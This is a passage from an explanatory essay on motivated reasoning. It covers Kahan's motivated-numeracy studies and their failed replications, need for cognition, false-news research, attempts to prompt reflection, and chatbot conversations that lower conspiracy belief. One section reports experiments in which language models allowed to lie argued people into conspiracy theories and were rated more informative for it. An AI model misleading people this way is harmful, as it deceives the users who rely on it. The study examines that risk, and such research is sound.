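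An example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how to tell these possibilities apart. People answer a hard question about evidence, and some of them will welcome the correct answer while others won't. Weak reasoners get it right 45% of the time when they welcome the answer and 35% when they don't, a gap of 10 points. The table shows how strong reasoners might do under each prediction.

| If strong reasoners are | Right when the answer is welcome | Right when it is unwelcome | Gap |
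|---|---|---|---|
| Less biased than weak ones | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| More biased | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Equally biased | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

In all three rows, strong reasoners do at least as well as weak ones on both kinds of answer. As in the hospital example, the question is whether the gap between the two kinds of answer differs between strong and weak reasoners. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. Nearly all the studies that looked for one used political questions, and most measured how well people reason rather than how much they enjoy it.

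### A misleading table about gun laws

The best-known study is by the American legal scholar Dan Kahan and three psychologists (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and one problem about the results of an invented study. In one version of the problem, the invented study compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't.

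| | Crime rose | Crime fell | All cities | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the first two columns of numbers. They had to say whether cities with the ban were more likely to have an increase or a decrease in crime than cities without it.

Crime was less likely to rise in cities with the ban. It rose in 223 of the 298 cities with the ban (74.8%) and 107 of the 128 without it (83.6%). Someone who compares only 223 with 107 will wrongly conclude that the ban backfired, because more than twice as many cities had the ban. Someone who looks only at the top row, and compares the 223 cities where crime rose with the 75 where it didn't, will also get the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would fail.

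Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the ban look good at first glance and bad after the division. Two more versions replaced the gun ban with a cream for skin rashes. Each participant saw only one version. Overall, 59% gave the wrong answer.

Numeracy helped a lot with the skin cream problem. Among people who answered at least four of the nine numeracy questions correctly, which put them in the upper half, 48% solved it. Among those who answered seven or more correctly, 75% did.

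### When the answer is unwelcome

With the gun ban, numeracy clearly helped only when people could be expected to like the correct answer. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare a person who answered seven questions correctly on the numeracy test with a person of the same politics who answered three correctly.

| Politics | Correct answer | Advantage of the more numerate person |
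|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | The ban went with less crime (welcome) | 32 points |
| Conservative Republican | The ban went with more crime (welcome) | 21 points |
| Liberal Democrat | The ban went with more crime (unwelcome) | 11 points |
| Conservative Republican | The ban went with less crime (unwelcome) | 3 points |

Their explanation is that numerate people check the numbers only when they dislike what they see at first glance. Suppose a numerate liberal glances at the first version and thinks that the ban increased crime. She doesn't like this, so she works out the percentages and discovers her mistake. With the headings swapped, she thinks at first glance that the ban reduced crime. She hoped for this result, so she doesn't check it and gets it wrong. A less numerate liberal may be just as unhappy with the first version but can't find the mistake.

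As a result, the more numerate people disagreed more along party lines, with a gap of about 45 points between the two parties, compared with 25 among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. They think it makes sense for each individual, because one person's opinion about guns won't change the crime rate, but she could lose friends by disagreeing with her own side. On this account, people mainly want to stay on good terms with their side, which is a different kind of comfort from believing that a tumour hasn't grown.

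The more numerate people did better than the less numerate in every row of the table, by about 17 points on average, but their bias affected when they used their skill. The finding therefore doesn't show that clever people are worse at facing facts, though it became famous partly because it seems to.

The evidence was also weaker than its fame suggests. The 20-point difference between the two party gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4. The margin on the 11-point advantage was 20 points, so numeracy may have helped liberals with the unwelcome answer too. In the table, most of the extra disagreement came from the version in which the ban was associated with less crime. In that version, numeracy widened the gap between the parties by 29 points (32 minus 3), compared with 10 (21 minus 11) in the other.

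Kahan and colleagues also found, though they hadn't predicted it, that a person with average numeracy and middling politics was about 26 percentage points more likely to get the problem right when the data linked the gun ban to more crime than when they linked it to less. The researchers suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected the ban to fail. If so, some of the answers reflected what people already believed about gun bans rather than which party they supported.

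### Rating a test of open-mindedness

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, reported a similar pattern with the Cognitive Reflection Test. After taking the test, 1,750 Americans rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that it was good evidence of how open-minded someone is. Before they gave this rating, Kahan told some of them that people who accept the evidence for climate change did better on the test, and told others that people who reject it did better. A third group heard neither claim.

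In the third group, left-leaning and right-leaning people both rated the test 3.0 on average. Among people who had heard that believers in climate change did better on it, those on the left rated it 3.5 and those on the right 2.4. Among people who had heard that sceptics did better, those on the right rated it 3.1 and those on the left 2.6. Both sides rated the test higher when they had heard that their own side did better, and by about the same amount.

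Reflective people were more politically divided over the test than others, but only in the group that had heard that sceptics did better. In that group, the political gap in the chance of endorsing the test was 28 points wider among people who had solved two of the three problems than among people who had solved none. In the group that had heard that believers did better, the gap was 8 points wider, which could be due to chance.

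Kahan suggests that people with low scores may have misread the claim that climate believers are closed-minded, because Americans hear it less often than the same claim about sceptics. This is plausible, but he thought of it after seeing the results. Earlier beliefs could also explain some of the division, because a liberal who already thinks sceptics are closed-minded has a reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do well.

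### Arguing over a failed replication

Many researchers have since looked for motivated numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent study that found it, in Australia, along with six that did not and three with mixed results.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported in the summary of *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* that they had "failed to replicate" the effect. Kahan objected in an email to them that their study could not have tested his result, because it had far fewer participants, who also differed too little in their politics and numeracy. He thought that casual readers would believe the summary and that he would have to spend time correcting them. The statistician Andrew Gelman later published the exchange on his blog as *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018).

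Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word and that the small sample probably explained the result. Sloman stood by the report, replying that they had few conservatives but had given each person more problems to solve, and that their pattern was the opposite of Kahan's. Gelman sided with Kahan about the wording, though a commenter on Gelman's blog thought the original study was also weak.

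Kahan was right about the numbers. Another commenter put the sample at 55 people. If 1,111 people gave a margin of error of 16 points, 55 people answering one question each would give about 70. Asking each person several questions would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to detect a difference of 20 points.

This objection doesn't apply to all the failures, though. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) had about 3,000 participants and still found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias, although Stagnaro and colleagues count its results as mixed. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, so there was no political bias for numeracy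 to increase.

### A larger test with five topics

Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to answer Kahan's objections. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. Each person answered a problem about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, which used the same four numbers as the original study. About four times as many people saw a political problem as in the original, but only about a fifth of them saw the one about guns.

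People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics. More numerate people were more often correct, and numeracy helped about equally with welcome and unwelcome answers (0.111 and 0.110 in the statistical model). The interaction between numeracy and whether the answer was welcome was 0.002, whereas it would have been about 0.11 if numeracy had helped only with welcome answers.

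These results closely match the prediction that good and bad reasoners are equally biased. They also held when the researchers used a model based on odds instead of percentage points, so they don't depend on whether one measures bias in absolute or proportional terms.

The individual topics show why one shouldn't rely on a single result. On gun control, less numerate people did 19 points better when the answer was welcome, while more numerate people did only 2 points better. This is the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues found and would support the popular claim. On taxes, the pattern was closer to the original finding. Neither pattern was statistically reliable, and some variation among five topics is to be expected by chance.

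The study also gives some evidence of a political bias that isn't just a matter of earlier beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues had first asked people for their views on the topic. Among people with similar earlier beliefs, the chance of answering correctly was 8.1 points higher when the correct answer suited their politics. Agreement with earlier beliefs separately raised that chance by 6.1 points, and numeracy didn't detectably change either figure. But a short question can't capture everything a person believes about health care, so some of the 8.1 points may come from beliefs the researchers didn't measure.

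### Better reasoners and their earlier beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) found some evidence that good reasoners rely more on what they already believe, even if they are no more loyal to their party. In the three studies reported in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, people's political identity affected how they judged evidence, but no more so among the best reasoners. Their earlier factual beliefs had a larger effect among the best reasoners.

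Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reached a similar conclusion after giving the gun and skin cream problems to 1,000 Americans. Numeracy did not reliably increase bias in favour of people's politics. In an unplanned analysis, numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their prior beliefs, for both the skin cream and the gun ban. More than half of those asked about the cream thought it would probably make rashes worse. Hardly anyone can have wished for that, so wishes are unlikely to explain the effect.

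This study is hard to rely on, however, because its participants were right 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. They got the skin cream problem right only 37% of the time when the data agreed with their earlier beliefs and 61% of the time when it didn't, the opposite of what ordinary bias would produce. Many of them may have been guessing or using a shortcut that happened to line up with their beliefs.

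If better reasoners do rely more on their earlier beliefs, that might be as sensible as Nadia's doubts about the migraine trial. *Bayesian or Biased?* (2020), also by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, directly tested whether better reasoners change their minds by the right amount. The researchers asked Americans how likely various politically charged claims were to be true, gave them information that was useful but sometimes wrong, and asked again. They then compared the answers with what Bayes' rule required.

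Say that Elena thinks there is a 60% chance that crime fell under a president she likes. A source that is right three times out of four now reports that crime rose. The chance that it fell is then

0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) ≈ 33%

If the source had reported that crime fell, the figure would have been 82%. If Elena rises to 82% after the good news but drops only to 50% after the bad, she is biased in a way that her starting belief can't explain.

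In two studies, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figures. The researchers found little sign that these people were more politically biased. This is good evidence that reflection helps people respond properly to new information. Hope may still have affected their starting beliefs, as it did Jonas's.

### Measuring need for cognition directly

These studies don't directly test the claim about people who dislike thinking, because being good at reasoning isn't the same as enjoying it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) tested that claim in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, with 556 people in Britain and then another 1,198. Participants filled in the 18-statement Need for Cognition Scale and said how strongly they supported stricter rules on carbon dioxide emissions. Some days later, they judged two invented studies of such rules.

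One study showed that the rules reduced emissions, and the other that they increased them. Both used tables like the one about guns, and one had the same four numbers as the gun table. People answered on a scale from 1 (the rules increase emissions) to 6 (the rules decrease them), so they could differ about how strong the evidence was. They could reasonably do so, because with the numbers in the gun table, a difference as large as 8.8 points would turn up about one time in twenty even if the rules had no effect.

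The two studies were equally strong, so an unbiased person who gives the first a 5 should give the second a 2. Hutmacher and colleagues measured departures from this balance with a directional bias score, which can be written as

directional bias = answer to the favourable study + answer to the unfavourable study − 7

A positive score means the person leans towards thinking the rules work. The absolute bias score is the same number without its sign, so it measures how unbalanced the answers are in either direction. The first three rows of the table are examples from Hutmacher and colleagues.

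| | Favourable study | Unfavourable study | Directional bias | Absolute bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased in favour of the rules | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Biased against the rules | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Thinks that both studies favour the rules | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reads both studies backwards | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a score of zero doesn't mean a person understood anything. The absolute score is also a rough measure of whether people noticed that the studies disagreed, because someone who answered 4 to both would score only 1.

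People who supported the rules tended to have higher directional scores, so their attitudes did sway their judgment, but the correlations were only .09 and .11. In a study of mask mandates with the same design, the correlation was .34, so the topic seems to matter a lot.

Need for cognition made no detectable difference to this bias. In the larger study, an increase of one standard deviation in support for the rules raised the directional score by 0.23 points for people with average need for cognition and by 0.22 points for people one standard deviation above average. In the smaller study, the figures were 0.18 and 0.22. People who enjoyed thinking had about the same absolute scores as everyone else, while more numerate people had slightly lower ones.

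Together, the two studies are good evidence against a big difference in bias between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. When their results are combined, an increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition changes the effect of people's attitudes by about 0.01 points, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.10. The average effect is only about 0.21, so the bias of someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition could be anywhere from a little more than half the average person's to almost one and a half times as large.

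Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking care more about being accurate but also hold stronger attitudes, which are harder to change, and that these two tendencies may cancel out. Participants with a higher need for cognition did report stronger attitudes about the rules (correlations of .18 and .23). But attitude strength made no reliable difference to the results, which counts against this explanation. Perhaps how much people enjoy thinking has little to do with this kind of bias.

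As in most research on this subject, the effect of people's attitudes may come partly from their beliefs about whether the rules would work, because the studies measured only support for the rules.

### Believing false news

Researchers can also test this with false news stories, because many of them favor one political side. If people use their reasoning to defend their party, reflective people should be especially good at convincing themselves that false stories favoring their side are true. But if people believe false stories because they don't stop to think, reflective people should doubt even those that suit their politics.

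Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested these predictions in *Lazy, not biased*. They showed real and false headlines to 3,446 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, and asked how accurate each one was. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test believed fewer of the false headlines and were better at telling them from the real ones. This was also true of headlines that suited their own politics. The strength of the link between reflection and belief depended on how plausible a headline was, not on which side it favoured.

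People were also better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their politics. This is hard to explain if wanting a story to be true stops people from using their judgment. The reason may be that people know more about stories their own side cares about.

Pennycook and Rand conclude that people fall for false news mainly because they don't think enough. The results fit this well, but they don't show that it is the whole explanation. Low scores can also come from a lack of skill. And a lack of thought can explain why some people believe more false stories than others without explaining why they might prefer stories that favour their own party. People who think more and people who think less could share that preference equally, as they did in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues.

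### Science and political loyalty

Surveys also supported Kahan's theory, finding that the most scientifically literate Democrats and Republicans disagreed the most about climate change. But the people who reason best may also have read the most about the subject, often from sources on their own side, and that reading could divide them even if their wishes played no part.

The pattern doesn't seem to be general either. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023) asked people about a wide range of contested scientific questions and found little disagreement between political camps on most of them. Better reasoners generally agreed more with the scientific evidence, and there was only weak evidence that reasoning ability made political disagreement worse. Basic knowledge of science was the most consistent predictor of what people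 believed. In two further studies about climate change, trying to strengthen people's political motives did not drive the better reasoners further apart.

Reflection may still work differently in people who don't care much about evidence. In Yilmaz and Ståhl's first study, doing well on the reflection problems went with accepting more science among conservatives who placed a high value on rationality, but with accepting less among those who placed a low value on it. One would expect this if people used their reasoning ability to serve whatever goals they had. However, the finding comes from one subgroup in one study, and it builds on a simpler result for science that the second study didn't replicate.

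Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, developed a measure of political bias for individuals. They asked Germans whether factual claims were true or false. Some of the correct answers suit the left (Arctic summer ice has shrunk since 1980) and others suit the right (making an electric car takes more energy than making a petrol one). A person who judges one kind of claim much better than the other counts as biased.

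In a study of 1,359 people, this bias was distinct from formal education and political knowledge. People who were biased about climate and energy also tended to be biased about crime and migration, so political bias may partly be a separate trait. But someone who reads only left-wing newspapers will learn more facts that suit the left, and the measure can't easily distinguish the effect of that reading from the effect of the person's wishes.

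### What this does to the fourth claim

The evidence so far does not support the claim that comfort has a stronger effect on people who dislike thinking than on others. The results of Stagnaro and colleagues resemble the invented hospital table at the start, in which comfort had the same effect on both groups. The one direct test of need for cognition had similar results, as did an earlier study of climate change that Hutmacher and colleagues cite. Kunda's suspicion that good thinkers would be more biased has little more support.

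The popular claim could still be true in situations that researchers have hardly tested. Someone judging a table about carbon emissions has little to fear from the answer, and party loyalty may sway people differently than the fear of dying does. A better test would give several hundred people the Need for Cognition Scale before they judge striped patterns under the threat of an electric shock. People who enjoy thinking might be less biased, though perhaps only on tasks like counting dots, where extra effort gives them better evidence.

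## Trying to make people reflect more

Most of the studies so far compared people who already reflected a lot with people who reflected less, so they can't show that reflection itself makes anyone give up an unsupported belief. To show that, researchers have to make randomly chosen people reflect more and see whether they end up believing unsupported claims less than everyone else does.

It isn't enough to measure belief afterwards. Suppose a training session raises people's scores on reflection problems by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers their belief in conspiracy theories by 0.1. If the session affects belief only by way of reflection, then

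effect of reflection on belief = change in belief / change in reflection = −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2

A person who came to reflect one standard deviation more would therefore believe 0.2 standard deviations less. But if the session doesn't change reflection, the bottom of the fraction is zero, and we can't estimate reflection's effect however much belief changes. The condition about how the session works also matters, because a session that makes it obvious what the researchers hope to hear could change the answers people give but not what they believe.

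### Statues and hard-to-read fonts

The easiest method is priming, a brief prompt meant to make people think analytically without their noticing. Swami, Voracek and colleagues (2014) reported in *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories* that it worked. In one study, they had people unscramble sentences. In another, they used a hard-to-read font, on the theory that people think more carefully when reading is difficult.

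Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović (2024), in *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, repeated both studies as a registered report, meaning the journal judged the plan before anyone knew the results. They tested the sentences on 302 people and the fonts on 488, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. Neither prompt made people think more analytically or lowered their belief in conspiracy theories.

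Research on religion followed the same pattern. In 2012, Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan published four experiments in which prompts meant to make people reflect seemed to weaken religious belief. In one, 57 people looked at pictures of a statue for two minutes and then rated their belief in God out of 100. The average was 41 among those who saw Rodin's *The Thinker* and 62 among those who saw an ancient Greek discus thrower, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations (d = 0.59).

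Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated this experiment with 941 people at three colleges and online, after Gervais had checked their materials. People who saw *The Thinker* believed in God very slightly more than the others (0.07), and the plausible range allows for at most a very small decrease. Participants also showed the expected bias on a question about a gambler's dice that reliably produces it, so inattention can't explain the result.

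The pictures probably never made anyone reflect. Gervais and Norenzayan had checked their prompts on small groups, with tasks such as noticing that "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" should say Noah. Sanchez and colleagues compare these checks with later, larger ones that used the Cognitive Reflection Test. The table shows how much each prompt improved people's reasoning, in standard deviations, with the number of people in brackets.

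| Prompt | Early check | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at *The Thinker* | 0.86 (40) | −0.04 (247) |
| Unscrambling sentences | 1.04 (40) | 0.03 (846) |
| Hard-to-read text | | −0.01 (7,367) |

Participants in the failed replications reflected no more than usual, so these studies are good evidence against the prompts but hardly any evidence about the effects of reflection. Another team did replicate one of the 2012 experiments, using Turkish students.

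### An average that is too good

In the supplement to their meta-analysis, Yelbuz and colleagues pooled the four experiments on conspiracy belief that reported a usable effect size. On average, trying to make people reflect lowered belief by 0.36 standard deviations. They warn against relying on this figure. Detecting an effect of that size nine times out of ten takes about 330 people, and none of the experiments had that many. The p-values also lacked the cluster of very small values that a real effect should produce, which suggests that unsuccessful experiments went unpublished. Three of the four experiments came from the same country.

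The figure is also suspiciously large. Reflection and conspiracy belief correlate at only −.19. Even if that correlation came entirely from reflection reducing belief, a fall of 0.36 would require people to reflect almost two standard deviations more (0.36 / 0.19), which would take an average person past about 97% of the population. It is hard to believe that a few minutes of unscrambling sentences could do this. With the correlation corrected for imprecise tests (−.25), the required increase would still be implausible, at about 1.4 standard deviations.

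Sanchez and colleagues reason similarly about religion, concluding that experimenters need either very powerful ways of changing how people think or very large samples. For conspiracy belief, a method that raised reflection by half a standard deviation could be expected to lower belief by just under 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 4,700 people to have a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

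### Practising on trick questions

Debiasing training is a more direct method. In the usual version, people answer three questions designed to prompt common mistakes, such as overlooking the false detail that Moses, rather than Noah, had the ark, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They then see the correct answers with explanations, write down what they have learned, and are told to rely on reflection in the next task.

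Getting people to reflect more improves their reasoning, at least for a while. In an online experiment with 3,667 people in Britain, researchers compared eight ways of doing this and tested each with problems that have tempting wrong answers. The longer form of debiasing training raised scores the most. Asking people to justify their answers and paying them for correct ones also seem to help. Having people recall a time when careful reasoning had helped them, or wait briefly before answering, did not raise scores. Neither did telling them to rely on reason, so advice to think carefully may not work well.

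Bayrak, Sümer and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief*, used debiasing training to test whether reflection changes belief. They first confirmed across 48 cultures that more reflective people tend to believe less in conspiracies. This correlation was stronger outside the rich Western countries where most of this research takes place. In an experiment in one of these less-studied settings, the training reduced both general conspiracy belief and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, with a larger effect on general belief.

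This is the best evidence that reflection itself reduces unsupported beliefs, because the researchers chose a method known to change reflection and registered their plan in advance. It still needs replicating, given how the earlier experiments fared. The training also does more than make people willing to stop and check. People who have just learned that vivid examples distort judgment have a new argument against many conspiracy theories, and they may also have worked out that the researchers want them to be sceptical.

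It is also unclear what kind of change the training produces. Bayrak, Kayatepe and colleagues (2025) contrast three accounts of how reflection affects conspiracy beliefs about vaccines. If people reason to defend their views, reflection should strengthen the views they already hold. If reflection makes people more accurate, they should believe fewer false claims and more true ones. If it only makes people doubt whatever they consider, they should believe fewer claims of both kinds. An average fall in conspiracy belief fits greater accuracy and general doubt equally well. To tell these two apart, researchers would have to include true claims, as they do when they measure discernment.

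Other attempts to encourage reflection have had mixed results. *Fighting fire with fire* (2025) describes the effects of reflection prompts and analytic reasoning on conspiracy belief as limited or dependent on context. When researchers asked believers to think about what they were unsure of in their own theories, some people's beliefs weakened even when no one argued with them. Perhaps reflection helps more when people think about the belief itself than when they think about an unrelated question, such as the one about Moses.

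### Paying people for effort

Training people to catch mistakes doesn't make them enjoy thinking. *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to change that by rewarding people for effort. In the laboratory, 121 people did a memory task and earned more when they tried harder, which the researchers judged from their cardiovascular responses. The participants then chose how difficult a set of maths problems to do, knowing that they would no longer earn anything for their performance.

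Rewarding effort rather than success matters because rewarding success would mostly favour people who were already good at the task. People whose reward had depended on effort went on to choose harder maths problems, and Clay and colleagues found the same tendency in five online experiments with 1,457 people. So people's dislike of mental effort seems to depend partly on how their effort has been rewarded in the past.

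People may choose a harder problem out of habit, or because they think the researchers approve of hard work, rather than because they enjoy it. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for signs of pleasure in people's faces before, during and after mental effort. In a study of 194 people, they tested whether earlier rewards for effort would bring out these signs in a later task. They report that cognitive challenges trigger physical responses associated with pleasure. This gives some support to the idea that effort can be rewarding in itself, though the smiling muscles could also twitch from relief or amusement.

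These experiments used maths problems. To affect belief in horoscopes, a preference for harder problems would have to last, spread to other kinds of thinking, and then change what people believe. The effect on belief is likely to be small. Need for cognition correlates at about −.16 with conspiracy belief, so even if the whole correlation were causal, raising the trait by half a standard deviation would lower belief by only 0.08 standard deviations. Reducing conspiracy belief is therefore not a strong reason for teachers to reward effort, though they may have other good reasons.

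### Giving believers evidence

All these methods try to change how people think and leave them to find the evidence themselves. Giving people the evidence has been much more effective. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some of them then discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated AI model, which was told to answer their particular reasons with facts. The others talked to it about something unrelated.

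Among 2,044 believers, discussing the theory lowered belief by about 20%. Someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure, so most people did not become sceptics. But the effect lasted at least two months, occurred even in people with entrenched beliefs, and extended to conspiracy theories that the conversation did not cover.

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size, and their corrected data release of September 2026 still gives the figure of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch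 that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Later studies have generally found smaller effects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested 955 people with a newer model, GPT-4o, and found that conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points, or about 12%. The effect may have been smaller because the conversations lasted only two rounds. Belief in other unsupported claims, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by 5 points. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy with a chatbot became 7 points less sure of it, while a control group hardly changed. About 12% of the chatbot group crossed the midpoint of the scale from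 belief to doubt, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group.

The method also works on theories that are only days old. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, researchers had Americans who suspected a plot discuss it with a language model for five turns. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* involved 789 people and reports an effect of 0.38 standard deviations. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, suggests this is useful because chatbots can counter a theory before it becomes entrenched.

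### Why the conversations work

The conversation seems to work mainly because of the facts the model presents. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. It made little difference whether the model said it was trying to change their minds, invited them to a debate, or simply offered information. The only version that failed was one in which the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counter-evidence.

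This is a problem for the idea that people hold conspiracy theories because they want to believe them, since a few paragraphs of facts shouldn't dislodge a belief that meets a strong need. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the idea on a belief tied to party loyalty, with 1,802 Republicans who thought that the 2020 American election had involved fraud. Arguments fitted to people's values worked no better than arguments fitted to the information they relied on. The most convinced people changed their minds the most, though they also had the most room to change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that such conversations also reduced belief in theories with deep ties to religious and ethnic identity.

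The results fit Kunda's view that people need a reasonable case for what they want to believe better than they fit the idea that comfort makes people unresponsive to evidence. A chatbot that knows the details of the Kennedy assassination can rebut a believer's case, whatever the believer wants to be true. Since belief usually falls only partway, wanting to believe could still explain some of the belief that remains.

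It may also matter who people think they are talking to. Boissin and colleagues told some people they were talking to an expert and others that it was an AI, and found no difference. Ballot and colleagues found that belief fell almost twice as far when people thought they were talking to a human. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been more trusting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a model less persuasive after a warning that it was politically biased. That may be loyalty to their own side, but it is also sensible to trust a source less if someone credible says it is biased.

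### Persuading people of falsehoods

If believers change their minds because they weigh evidence well, it should be harder for a chatbot to talk people into a conspiracy theory than out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie.

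The models substantially raised belief in conspiracy theories as well as lowering it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People even rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative. But arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation. Telling a model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

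So a fall in belief after one of these conversations doesn't show that the person has become more reflective. She may have checked the argument, or she may have accepted it because it sounded well informed, much as people in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually adopted a chatbot's wrong answers. The conversations correct false beliefs largely because someone made sure the facts were right.

In *Just the facts*, the conversations had larger effects on people who scored higher for actively open-minded thinking, as one would expect if the questionnaire measures willingness to change one's mind. The method may therefore work best on the people who need it least, since they tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories to begin with.

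We don't yet know whether enjoying thought makes a similar difference. People with a high need for cognition pay slightly more attention to the quality of arguments, so they might learn more from a good one. But the chatbot does the tedious work of finding the relevant facts and fitting them to the person's own reasons, so someone who would never spend an evening reading about jet fuel and steel beams may be willing to read three replies about them.
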